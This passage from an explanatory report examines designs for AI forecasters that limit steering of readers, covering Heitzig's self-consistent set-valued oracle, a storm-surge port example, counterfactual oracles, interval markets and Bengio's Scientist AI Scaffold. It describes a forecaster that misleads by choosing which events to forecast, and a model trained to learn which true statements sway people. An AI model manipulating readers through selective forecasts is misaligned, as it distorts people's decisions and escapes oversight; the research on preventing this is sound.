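A report $C$ is self-consistent if $F(C) = C$, meaning that it contains exactly the probabilities that can result from narrowing it down. Enlarging $C$ never removes anything from $F(C)$, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem there is a smallest self-consistent set. The oracle must report that set, so it has no choice about what to report.

This changes nothing for the height of the water, because announcements don't affect it. $f(C)$ is therefore the same number for every report, and the rule returns 26% for "over 2 m" and 10% for "over 3 m".

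Ship damage is different because it depends on whether the port closes. Suppose the harbour master closes the port if a forecast puts the chance of damage at 20% or more. No single number is self-consistent, because announcing 26% closes the port and makes the chance zero, while announcing 0% leaves the port open and makes it 26%. Heitzig's construction starts with the chance if there were no report, which is 26%, then adds the 0% that would follow from reporting 26%. It stops there because reporting either or both of these values would not lead to a third, so the canonical answer is "0% or 26%".

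Heitzig's rule takes the event as given. It determines what the office should report about ship damage, but not whether the office should forecast ship damage, a surge over 2 m or a surge over 3 m. Heitzig extends the rule to whole distributions, but somebody still has to choose the quantity to forecast.

Some choices also remain for a single event. In a worked version of the startup example, the chance of success with no report is 40%. The smallest set then includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A variant that includes every self-consistent number gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which is better. Designers would have to choose one in advance, which would give the discretion to them instead of the oracle.

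Heitzig suggests that Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold use the rule to break ties between self-consistent answers. The rule would be easier to audit than human judgment, but it may give several answers, and the Scaffold releases only one.

### What researchers have tested

| Design | Evidence in these works |
| --- | --- |
| Scientist AI | Proofs and informal arguments |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Argument only |
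| Counterfactual oracle | One experiment with a small neural network |
| Interval markets | One live market with 365 dates, and simulations of the linked markets |
| Set-valued oracle | Proofs and a worked numerical example |
| Reader's questions, full curves, registered lists | In practical use, but no test of whether they reduce steering |
| Rival restatements | Argument only |

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained their network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. It learned only from forecasts that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. The network behaved as the theory predicts, but the researchers chose every question, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a forecaster chooses the events.

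The live market forecast the opening day of a computer science building at Carnegie Mellon University. Traders could bet on any span of days by choosing a start and an end date. Othman and Sandholm report that it had by far the most outcomes of any prediction market at the time. They studied how traders performed and how prices responded to official news, but not what readers did with the forecast. Only simulated traders have used the linked markets. When money was split between a coarse level of 16 intervals and a fine level of 256, coarse prices settled almost as fast as in a purely coarse market, and the linked markets also provided finer detail.

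Researchers could test these designs directly and fairly cheaply by asking people to run an imaginary port using forecasts written by someone who earns a bonus whenever the port stays open. The forecaster would choose the events freely in one group and work under a different design in each of the others. Researchers would then count the costly decisions in each group.

### Events nobody thinks to ask about

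These designs restrict a forecaster that wants to mislead, but some would also restrict one that wants to help. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the surge will meet a flooded river and cut the only road to the hospital. No height at the harbour gauge describes this event. Residents who have never thought of it won't ask about it, and if the organiser hasn't registered it either, an office that can't propose events has no way to warn them.

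A complete ban on the office proposing events would be a mistake. The office could propose events but not decide which ones readers see. For example, if it added the hospital road to the register, with a full definition, it would have to publish a probability for that event in every later storm, even when the figure was inconvenient. Residents and rival forecasters could add events in the same way.

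This would still leave the office some influence. Merely naming an event can change what readers believe, as it did for the new harbour master. The list would also grow until few people read all of it, so somebody would have to decide what goes at the top.

One way to rank events is by how much money a reader would save by knowing their probabilities. In the original storm, knowing the chance of more than 2 m saves the port £300,000 on average, while knowing the chance of losing the hospital road saves it nothing. An ambulance service would rank the two events in the opposite order. Ranking events this way requires knowing each reader's costs, and it deliberately selects events for their effect on decisions. Such selection could be acceptable as an explicit rule in a Scaffold, where people can inspect it.

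Training a model to propose events by rewarding it when readers change their plans would be riskier, because the model would learn which true statements influence people. Bengio and colleagues exclude such rewards from the Predictor's training. Rewarding a proposer only for better predictions would avoid this problem, but it would do little to encourage the model to mention the hospital road, which helps explain almost nothing about the storm.
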